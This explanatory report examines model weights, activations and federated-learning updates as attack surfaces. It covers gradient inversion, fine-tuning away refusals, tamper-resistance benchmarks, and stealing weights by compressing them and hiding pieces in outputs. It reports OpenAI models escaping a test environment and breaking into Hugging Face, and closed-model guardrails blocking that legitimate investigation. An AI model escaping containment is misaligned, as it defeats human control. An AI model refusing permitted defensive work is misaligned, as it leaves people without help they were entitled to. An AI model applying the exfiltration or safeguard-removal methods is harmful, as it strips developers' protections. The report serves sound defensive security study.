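# Model weights, activations and federated learning updates as attack surfaces

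## What are weights, activations and updates, and what does access to each mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Such networks classify images, transcribe speech and run chatbots. Their security depends on who can access their weights, activations and updates. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, and they determine how it turns any input into an output. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes as it processes a particular input. When several parties train one network together without pooling their data, they exchange updates, which are changes to the weights that each party computes from its own examples.

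Weights, activations and updates are attack surfaces because an adversary with access to them can read something private or alter something other people rely on. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Activations contain traces of what a user typed or uploaded. Updates contain traces of training data and also change the shared model. The arithmetic connecting the three is short, and many of the attacks follow from it fairly directly.

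### Inside one layer

A network consists of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and adds a second list b, the bias:

h = Wx + b

The network then applies a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each entry of h separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result becomes the x of the next layer. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

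W and b are weights. The values of h, before and after the nonlinearity, are activations. So are the values of x, except in the first layer, where x is the raw input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. The model uses the same W for every user but computes a new h for each input.

For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs might have weights W = [[1, 2, 0], [0, 1, 1]] and biases b = (0, −1). The input x = (1, 0, 2) gives h = Wx + b = (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged because both entries are positive.

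Training uses a number called the loss, which is large when the model's output is far from the right answer. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss. Backpropagation computes the derivatives by starting at the loss and applying the chain rule backward through the network. At our layer, this gives a list δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to h, with one entry per output.

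The weight in row r and column c of W affects the loss only through the r-th entry of h, and that entry moves by x_c for each unit the weight moves. So the derivative for this weight is δ_r times x_c. For the whole matrix at once, G = δxᵀ. Suppose that δ = (0.5, −1). Then

G = [[0.5, 0, 1], [−1, 0, −2]]

The top row is x times 0.5 and the bottom row is x times −1. The middle column is zero because the middle input was zero, so changing those two weights would not have affected h. The gradient for the bias is δ.

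Real training handles examples in batches, and the products add up:

G = Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ

Here xᵢ is the layer's input for example i and δᵢ is the loss gradient at the layer's output, before the nonlinearity. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, derive the sum for any fully connected layer, one in which every output depends on every input. Their loss is averaged over the batch, so each δᵢ already contains a factor of one over the batch size. *SPEAR* (2024) writes the same sum as a product of two matrices and uses this to show that the rank of G, the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed the number of examples in the batch. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights in W, yet the gradient from a batch of eight has at most eight independent rows, and every other row is a weighted sum of those.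 This structure lets an attacker work back from gradients to data, as *Inverting Gradients* (2020) showed for fully connected layers.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

Text must be converted into numbers before a language model can process it. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Each token corresponds to one column of an embedding matrix, and that column is the token's embedding. *Transformadores* (2023), a Spanish-language introduction, gives pseudocode for this lookup. The embedding matrix is part of the model's weights, as is a second matrix that supplies a vector for the token's position in the text.

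Most current language models are transformers, networks whose attention mechanism lets the computation at one position use information from other positions. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode for them in about 50 lines. The design is short and public. A transformer with the right architecture but freshly initialised weights is useless, because nearly everything that costs money to produce is in the trained weights.

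At each layer, the model holds one vector per token position, called the hidden state. If each vector has d entries, a prompt of T tokens produces a T × d table of activations at every layer. In decoder-only text-generation models, the hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses this property to reconstruct prompts from hidden states. Because new tokens don't change earlier positions, serving software can also store the attention keys and values for those positions in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. This matters for security because these activations stay in memory for as long as the software keeps the cache.

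### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term "federated learning" at Google. They had phones in mind, where the useful training data is what people type and photograph. The phones, called clients, keep that data and send updates to a central server. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, split a typical round into five steps. With θ standing for all the weights together, and each client computing a single gradient, the round goes like this:

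1. The server selects c clients. Phones might qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each of them the current θ, along with a training program.
3. Client j runs the program on its own data and obtains a gradient Gⱼ.
4. The clients send their gradients back, and the server averages them.
5. The server moves the weights one step against the average, and the new θ' goes out to everyone in the next round.

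In one line, θ' = θ − η·(1/c)·ΣGⱼ, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step.

Suppose two clients train the toy layer from above as their shared model. The first client's gradient is G = [[0.5, 0, 1], [−1, 0, −2]]. The second client's input is (2, 0, 0), which gives h = (2, −1). ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so the second entry of this client's δ must also be zero. If δ = (1, 0), its gradient is [[2, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0]]. The average of the two gradients is [[1.25, 0, 0.5], [−0.5, 0, −1]]. With η = 0.1, the new weight matrix is [[0.875, 2, −0.05], [0.05, 1, 1.1]].

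The formula treats all clients alike, but McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of examples. They also note that the result is the same if every client takes the step itself and the server averages the resulting models. This lets a client take many steps before it reports. They call the many-step version Federated Averaging and the single-step version FedSGD. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes over its data takes 240 steps and returns the net change in its weights. That change is still a sum of products δxᵀ, but it has far more terms, and the client computes most of them at intermediate weights that the server never receives.

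Averaging works only because all the clients' models start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images each. When the two models started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same weights, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. The broadcast in step 2 is therefore hard to avoid, but it exposes the current weights to every selected client.

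One client's influence on the model depends on the setting. Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round as typical for phones, and 2 to 100 clients for organisations such as hospitals or banks. If all clients' updates are weighted equally, one phone among 5,000 contributes 0.02 per cent of the step, while one hospital out of two contributes half.

### Observing and controlling

Access to each surface takes two forms. Observing a surface means reading its numbers, and controlling it means changing those numbers or choosing them in the first place.

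| Surface | Observing | Controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An intruder copies a company's weight file and runs the model at home. | A supplier edits a model so that a chosen phrase switches on hidden behaviour, then publishes it. |
| Activations | The operator of a rented server reads the hidden states of a customer's prompt. | Someone with access to the running program adds a vector to the hidden states and shifts the answer. |
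| Updates | A server operator studies one hospital's update for traces of its patients' scans. | A participant sends an update that teaches the shared model to mislabel one kind of image. |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). It lists six attacker capabilities, including "model control", which covers planting a trigger in a model and sending malicious updates in federated learning. It adds that access can matter a great deal even to an attacker who can't modify anything, because it permits white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the system. Black-box attacks use only queries and the system's answers. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

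Some kinds of access in the table also provide others. Anyone who holds the weights can compute the activations for any input they choose, though not for an input that someone else typed on another machine. Anyone who controls an update has some control over the weights, and therefore over the activations the model computes afterwards. A thief can use a stolen copy of the weights anywhere, but an altered copy doesn't harm other people until they run it.

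### Where an adversary can stand

An outsider with a query interface has the least access. They send inputs and receive labels, scores or text. They may gain more access when the model ships inside a product. Avent and colleagues note that a model trained across phones may end up on hundreds of millions of devices, and that a fully compromised device gives white-box access. A phone's owner can thus go from querying the model to reading its weights without breaking into anyone else's computer.

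An intruder on the machine that runs the model may be able to read both weights and activations, and perhaps change them too. Hidden states could also leak without a complete takeover of the machine. Nikolaou and colleagues list a leaked key-value cache, a shared inference pipeline and an interface that exposes intermediate representations as possible routes. They present these as natural settings for their method and do not define a full adversarial model, so the list is not evidence of how often such leaks happen.

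A training participant receives the weights in every round it joins and chooses the update it sends back. A phone may take part only once, after which its copy of the model goes out of date, while an organisation in a small consortium can take part throughout. Papers may differ on whether a participant also sees other people's updates, so this needs checking in each one. *SPEAR++* (2025) describes its attacker as a participant with access to the gradients of the others. The server fits that description, but an ordinary client does not, because it receives only the new shared model, in which averaging hides the individual contributions.

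With very few clients, averaging does little to hide each client's gradient. In the toy round above, a client that knows η and sees both θ and θ' can work out the average gradient, double it and subtract its own to get exactly the other client's gradient. With 5,000 clients, the same method gives only the sum of the other 4,999 gradients.

The server has the most access. In the basic protocol, it receives every update separately and decides which weights everyone gets. McMahan and colleagues argued that federated learning could limit the attack surface "to only the device, rather than the device and the cloud", but conceded that clients still have to place some trust in the server. The rest of their argument depends heavily on that trust.

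The supplier of a model file controls every weight before delivery, but afterwards cannot see what the customer does with the model unless they have some further access. NIST counts both tampering by suppliers and malicious updates from federated clients as model poisoning, and notes that exposure grows as organisations build on models pre-trained by others.

### Honest-but-curious and malicious parties

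Researchers also classify adversaries by whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious party follows it but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) calls such a party "semi-honest". A malicious party breaks the protocol when doing so helps it. Both clients and servers can be either type.

Passive and active attacks are easy to distinguish when the attacker is the server. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), the passive server sends out an unmodified model and inspects the gradients that clients return. The active server also inspects the gradients, but it alters the model's weights and biases before sending it out. This helps because, in the formula for G, the δᵢ depend on the weights, and so do the xᵢ in every layer after the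 first. A server that chooses the weights can therefore influence what the clients' gradients contain.

Papers differ somewhat on how seriously to take the malicious server. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes honest-but-curious behaviour as the assumption behind most deployed systems and treats active manipulation as a separate threat that leaves anomalies clients can detect. *TIGER* (2026) says that malicious attacks can extract substantially more, and that they may be detectable when clients can audit the model or the protocol. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes that clients apply any parameters they receive without verification, but it does not allow the server to add layers or rewire the network.

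The main question is whether anyone inspects the models that participants receive. A consortium of hospitals could well do so, but nobody does it for a phone that trains overnight on its charger. In the round that Avent and colleagues describe, the server that sends the weights also sends the training program. They ask, but don't settle, whether a well-known operator could be treated as "trusted-but-verified", meaning able to cheat but extremely likely to be caught.

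An adversary can also combine roles. Avent and colleagues give the example of one who can observe everything on the server without influencing it and who fully controls some fraction of the clients. A privacy guarantee holds only against the combination of positions and powers its proof assumes, and it may weaken or fail against an adversary with more.

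## What does someone gain by obtaining a model's weights?

A company that sells access to a language model usually keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers send text and get text back, and the company controls how that text is processed. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's controls, whether they stole the file or downloaded it legally. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and modify. These open-weight models provide the best evidence of what someone gains by having the weights, because researchers can experiment on them openly.

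### Running the model without its provider

Many of a commercial model's safeguards are separate from its weights. The provider runs filters, which are programs that check what users send and what the model returns. It also keeps logs and closes the accounts of people who break its rules. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that anyone with the model can trivially disable them. They can do this by running the model without the filter programs.

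When someone runs a stolen or downloaded model themselves, the developer can no longer monitor its use, which probably matters as much as losing the filters. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run a copy of the model on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and very likely would not have known about the activity.

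The holder can also keep using a model after its developer withdraws it. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights and over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but existing copies would still work.

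### Retraining it

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, but further training, or fine-tuning, can weaken or remove these refusals because they depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can at best make this laborious. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", a word for models whose refusals have been removed.

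Retraining costs little partly because the holder need not change most of the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, LoRA with a rank of eight trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Refusal training may also be easy to undo because it leaves the unwanted knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely alters the capabilities themselves. If refusal training works this way, a little more training brings the knowledge back. The same fragility means that a company can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless documents from its own business.

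### Computing exact gradients

Backpropagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and one more application of the chain rule gives the derivative with respect to each input. For the toy layer with W = [[1, 2, 0], [0, 1, 1]] and δ = (0.5, −1), it is

Wᵀδ = (0.5, 0, −1)

Raising the first input slightly would increase the loss, raising the third would reduce it, and raising the second would have no effect to first order. An attacker who wants a wrong answer therefore knows which inputs to change and in which direction. Without the weights, they would have to estimate these numbers by sending many slightly different queries, which the provider could notice.

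Gradient-based attacks are harder on text than on images, because a token can't be changed by a small amount. The gradient only suggests which replacement tokens are worth trying, and whoever holds the weights can then run the model, without a rate limit, to see which ones work.

An attack found on the copy may also work on the original. If the provider still serves the same weights, the same complete input produces the same probabilities on both machines, apart from small numerical differences. But the attack can fail if the provider adds hidden instructions before the user's text, filters the result, or has retrained the model since the weights were copied. Attacks that change hidden states can't transfer to an ordinary public interface, because users can't submit hidden states through it. For example, O'Brien and colleagues used gradient descent to find changes to hidden states that made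 a model answer questions correctly.

### Testing for memorised training data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the texts in the training data. It raises some passages' probabilities enough that the model can reproduce them word for word, especially passages that occur many times. Someone with the weights can look for such passages by computing the loss on a candidate text. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it.

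Suppose the candidate is a person's name followed by a ten-digit phone number, with one token per digit. A model with no information about the number would give each digit a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of 2.3 per digit and a probability of one in ten billion for the whole number. If the weights instead give each digit a probability of 0.9, the loss per digit falls to about 0.1 and the probability of the whole number rises to 35 per cent, so the number was almost certainly in the training data.

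A low loss on ordinary prose is weaker evidence that the model trained on it, since the text may just be predictable. Comparing the loss with that of a model that never trained on the text helps to separate the two explanations. Weights can't be searched like an archive, so the holder needs either a complete guess at the text or the opening of a document that the model might continue. Most training documents leave too faint a trace to recover.

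Having a model's weights mostly helps someone search for memorised data on a larger scale. A provider can hide the probabilities, limit the number of queries and block outputs that look like personal data, but someone with the weights can see every probability for as many candidates as they have time to test. A developer who later learns that the model has memorised someone's records can retrain the version it serves, but existing copies of the old weights will still contain the records.

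### Skipping the cost of training

The International AI Safety Report, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, calls model weights "prohibitively expensive for most actors to develop independently". Someone who obtains the weights gets the result of that spending by copying a file. Modifying a model also takes far less training than making one, even for the small models in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens. Their largest attempt to retrain one used 305 million, about 1,800 times fewer, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

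A model's weights file doesn't include the methods that produced it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats training know-how as a separate asset, spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, though it adds that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The know-how is valuable in its own right. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only an eighth of the computation for the same result after two years, while a thief with only the weights file would still have the original model.

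Whoever obtains the weights must also supply the computers to run them. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes of memory, and each additional simultaneous user requires more. This is a modest obstacle for a government or a large criminal group that wants a private copy, but a serious one for anyone hoping to run a rival service. They also won't receive the developer's later improvements or fixes.

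### Can safeguards survive retraining?

If someone who holds the weights can retrain the model, a developer might try to train it in advance so that retraining fails. TAR, a method from 2024, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less effective. Defences of this kind have often looked better in their creators' tests than in independent ones. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found reports of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, where independent testers could confirm only several hundred.

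Hossain and colleagues therefore tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They set this limit because an attack can also ruin a model's general abilities. Without it, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent, and a model that damaged may comply with every request but be of little use.

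Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, and the undefended models with seven to eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Most of the models were small, but in a preliminary test, retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on only 64 examples brought its score to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

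TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on the general test, before any attack, from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from plain mistakes. Other defences worked against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. Booster, for example, cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, neither Booster nor a variant of TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any model, even after the researchers had tuned the defences.

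*Deep Ignorance* instead tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology. Their simplest filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, removing 8 to 10 per cent of the documents. A more selective version used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. They tested the models on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

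The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the relevant biology texts for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing defences applied after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid the main rival defence.

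When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could still use it. A second defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this, but nothing they tried withstood retraining and supplied passages together. They point out that anyone who can find such a passage could read it without the model.

They also write that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms, since someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more. They expect the main constraint to be good training data, and report that building the biology dataset, others like it and their tests cost over $200,000. I would give the data constraint more weight than the step count, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or of what quality.

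Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that it failed in one attempt on gpt-oss, and that it seems to work for whole scientific domains but not for some niche topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. Its value is an open question for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

### The open-weight dispute of 2026

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reported that the letter had 25 signatories at launch. The number soon passed 70, and Microsoft later put it at more than 270.

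The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find and fix more faults than one company can. They say that closed models can fail too, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes a related Nvidia blog post, which says that misuse is not unique to open systems and that defenders respond more slowly when they can't run advanced models on their own infrastructure.

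They had a recent example from that same month, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days on Anthropic's website. He denied ever seeking a ban and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he objects that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He also doubts that broad access favours defenders. For example, he fears that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence takes years.

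Both camps have money at stake. Closed-model companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open weights, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes, and many of the letter's signatories sell the chips and hosting that open models run on. OpenAI warned policymakers about powerful open models and then signed the letter, so it belongs to both camps. Others besides competitors share the concern about control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for a Brussels think tank, states that nobody can recall released weights and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards. Microsoft and Nvidia, who both signed the letter, have since told companies in joint guidance that safeguards run by a provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, as Help Net Security reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the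 security burden falls on enterprises*.

The experiments mostly support the critics on this point. Hossain and colleagues removed refusals from every model they tested. *Deep Ignorance* qualifies this finding, because a model needs no safeguard to withhold knowledge it never acquired, at least until someone pays to train it on that knowledge.

The same research gives some support to the argument for outside scrutiny. Hossain and colleagues could find out how much TAR reduced the model's capability because the defended weights were public. But finding a fault in a released model doesn't repair the copies people already have. Open-source software is only partly comparable, because its users can install a fix and usually want to.

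The two experiments and the Hugging Face incident don't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The experiments measured models' answers, without a defender or a real target, and the incident is a single case. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Tests of an open-weight model would have to include retraining it, because otherwise they would measure refusals that anyone with the weights can remove.

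## How could weights leave a guarded data centre, and what slows the theft?

The servers that hold a closed model's weights must send answers over the internet, and employees and suppliers need access to maintain them. A thief can try to use any of these routes to get a copy of the weights outside the developer's controls.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories and estimates who could use them, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system and going around it. The other five are exploiting weaknesses specific to AI; eavesdropping and gaining access to isolated networks; breaking in physically; attacking through suppliers; and bribing,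 extorting or planting staff.

Many of the 38 attack methods are mundane, such as guessing a password or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A few are exotic, such as picking up electromagnetic signals from computers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. The categories are largely independent, so even flawless software wouldn't stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights.

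RAND then defined five classes of attacker by their skill and resources, and a security level (SL) to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
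| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

The largest change comes between SL3 and SL4. A company at SL3 relies on carefully restricted software to guard the weights. At SL4, RAND assumes the attacker knows many flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered, so it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably beyond the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the two strongest.

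RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a state operation given top priority.

### How secure are the developers?

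METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but these policies give outsiders limited help in judging security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

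According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI say that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that their security keeps extremists from stealing the weights. This is a much weaker claim than being able to stop a state. The post doubts even this, and calls any claim to be secure against hacker groups dubious. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on recent incidents, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both are outside opinions and can't replace an audit.

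As of October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). But RAND, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of such a model leaked irreversibly.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. The second incident was a security failure but not a known weight theft, because people can use a model without having its weights.

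The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Why size protects weights

An engineer can steal a model's architecture by memorising it, but terabytes of weights are too much to memorise. Sending them over a network takes time, and each extra day gives the developer another chance to notice the theft.

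*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of this theft. The thief has already broken into a server and can read the weights, but can't enter the building with a USB drive. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so anything that doesn't look like a normal response would stand out. The thief therefore hides pieces of the weights inside normal-looking responses to accounts they control. Hiding data inside ordinary data is called steganography.

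The number of days needed is

T = (M / c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the number of times smaller that compression makes them. E is the number of bits the service sends to each account per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data. If the developer has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability

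(1 − p)^T

Suppose a theft takes 180 days and the developer has a 1 per cent chance of detecting it each day. The thief succeeds with probability 0.99^180, or 0.16. If the thief first compresses the weights by a factor of 16, the theft takes about 11 days and the probability rises to 0.89.

Brown and colleagues based their own figures on a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, or 3.6 terabytes. They assumed that the thief could use up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of the output, with 32-fold compression. With those upper limits, the formula gives the following times for different kinds of service.

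| What an average user receives daily | Data per account | Time uncompressed | Time compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

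Adding one image a day speeds up the theft about 51 times, more than the 32-fold compression does. A text-only service is much harder to steal from, as long as the server holding the language model doesn't also send out pictures and sound.

The daily chance of detection matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1 per cent, which gives the 188-day theft a 0.83 probability of success. At 1 per cent, that probability is 0.15. They also keep the daily chance constant however much data the thief sends, though they acknowledge that heavier activity might be easier to detect. The video row is therefore the least believable, because it assumes that the thief can control 200,000 accounts all receiving video at once without raising the chance of detection.

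### How far can a thief compress a model?

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, often to 8 or 4 bits per weight. They can't compress them much further because the models have to run quickly and well without more training. A thief can compress them further because the stolen copy doesn't have to run quickly or well right away, and the thief can repair the damage later by training it.

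Brown and colleagues exploit this with a clustering method. It divides the weights into small groups and builds a codebook, a short list of typical groups. It then replaces each group with the number of the closest entry. With a codebook of 256 entries, for example, one 8-bit number could stand for a group of eight weights, using 1 bit per weight instead of 16. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times, and retrains the reconstructed model.

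They tested the compression method on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original training used. The compressed model scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. At the same size, a leading method designed for models in normal use did no better than guessing. Random weights given the same retraining also scored at the level of guessing, which shows that the model's knowledge came from the compressed weights.

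This compression helps a thief less than it first appears to. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about a 14-fold reduction, although the paper calls it 16-fold. If the developer already runs the model at 4 bits per weight, the thief can take that version, and compressing it to 1.15 bits makes it only about 3.5 times smaller. At 0.58 bits per weight, still short of the 32-fold compression in the table, the small model's score dropped by eight points.

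The larger model they tested, Qwen2-7B, did worse. It fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per weight, though they retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model. More retraining would probably have helped, but they didn't test how much.

Their most alarming figure is a possible 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers lacked the computing resources to run full evaluations of the compressed model, so they based the figure on how closely its weights matched the originals numerically. The results for smaller models suggest that compression gets easier as models grow, but the 160-fold figure is an extrapolation until someone measures how well such a model works.

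A developer can try to make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model so that the rows of its weight matrices resembled each other less, but this made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder.

One proposed defence is to change the weights regularly without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. For example, two of the matrices in an attention layer affect the attention scores only through their product. The developer can multiply one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse, leaving the product unchanged. But a thief can use that product to line the pieces up again. Researchers who examined the defence recovered a single layer this way with little effort, though restoring the whole model looked much harder. The defence may add work for a thief, but it can't be relied on to stop them.

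### Limiting what leaves the building

A cap on outgoing data limits theft however the thief hides the data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. But a daily cap only slows a thief down. Two terabytes of weights compressed 16 times come to 125 gigabytes, which would take under two weeks to remove at 10 gigabytes a day if the thief could use the whole cap.

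Caps can also block legitimate users. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this. Some called caps an extremely useful tool that would barely affect customers, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Compressing the model's text before it leaves would permit a tighter cap, because text generally compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could answer short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply, so the strong model would need to send out very little data.

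The cap must also be somewhere an intruder can't remove it. RAND's SL4 puts it in hardware, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a cap set in software.

### Checking outputs for hidden data

A developer can also reduce how much hidden data each response carries by checking responses on a second, trusted server. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its computed probabilities. A program generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The trusted server should therefore choose the same tokens if it has the same model, prompt and seed. If the first server sent different tokens, someone may have altered them to carry a message.

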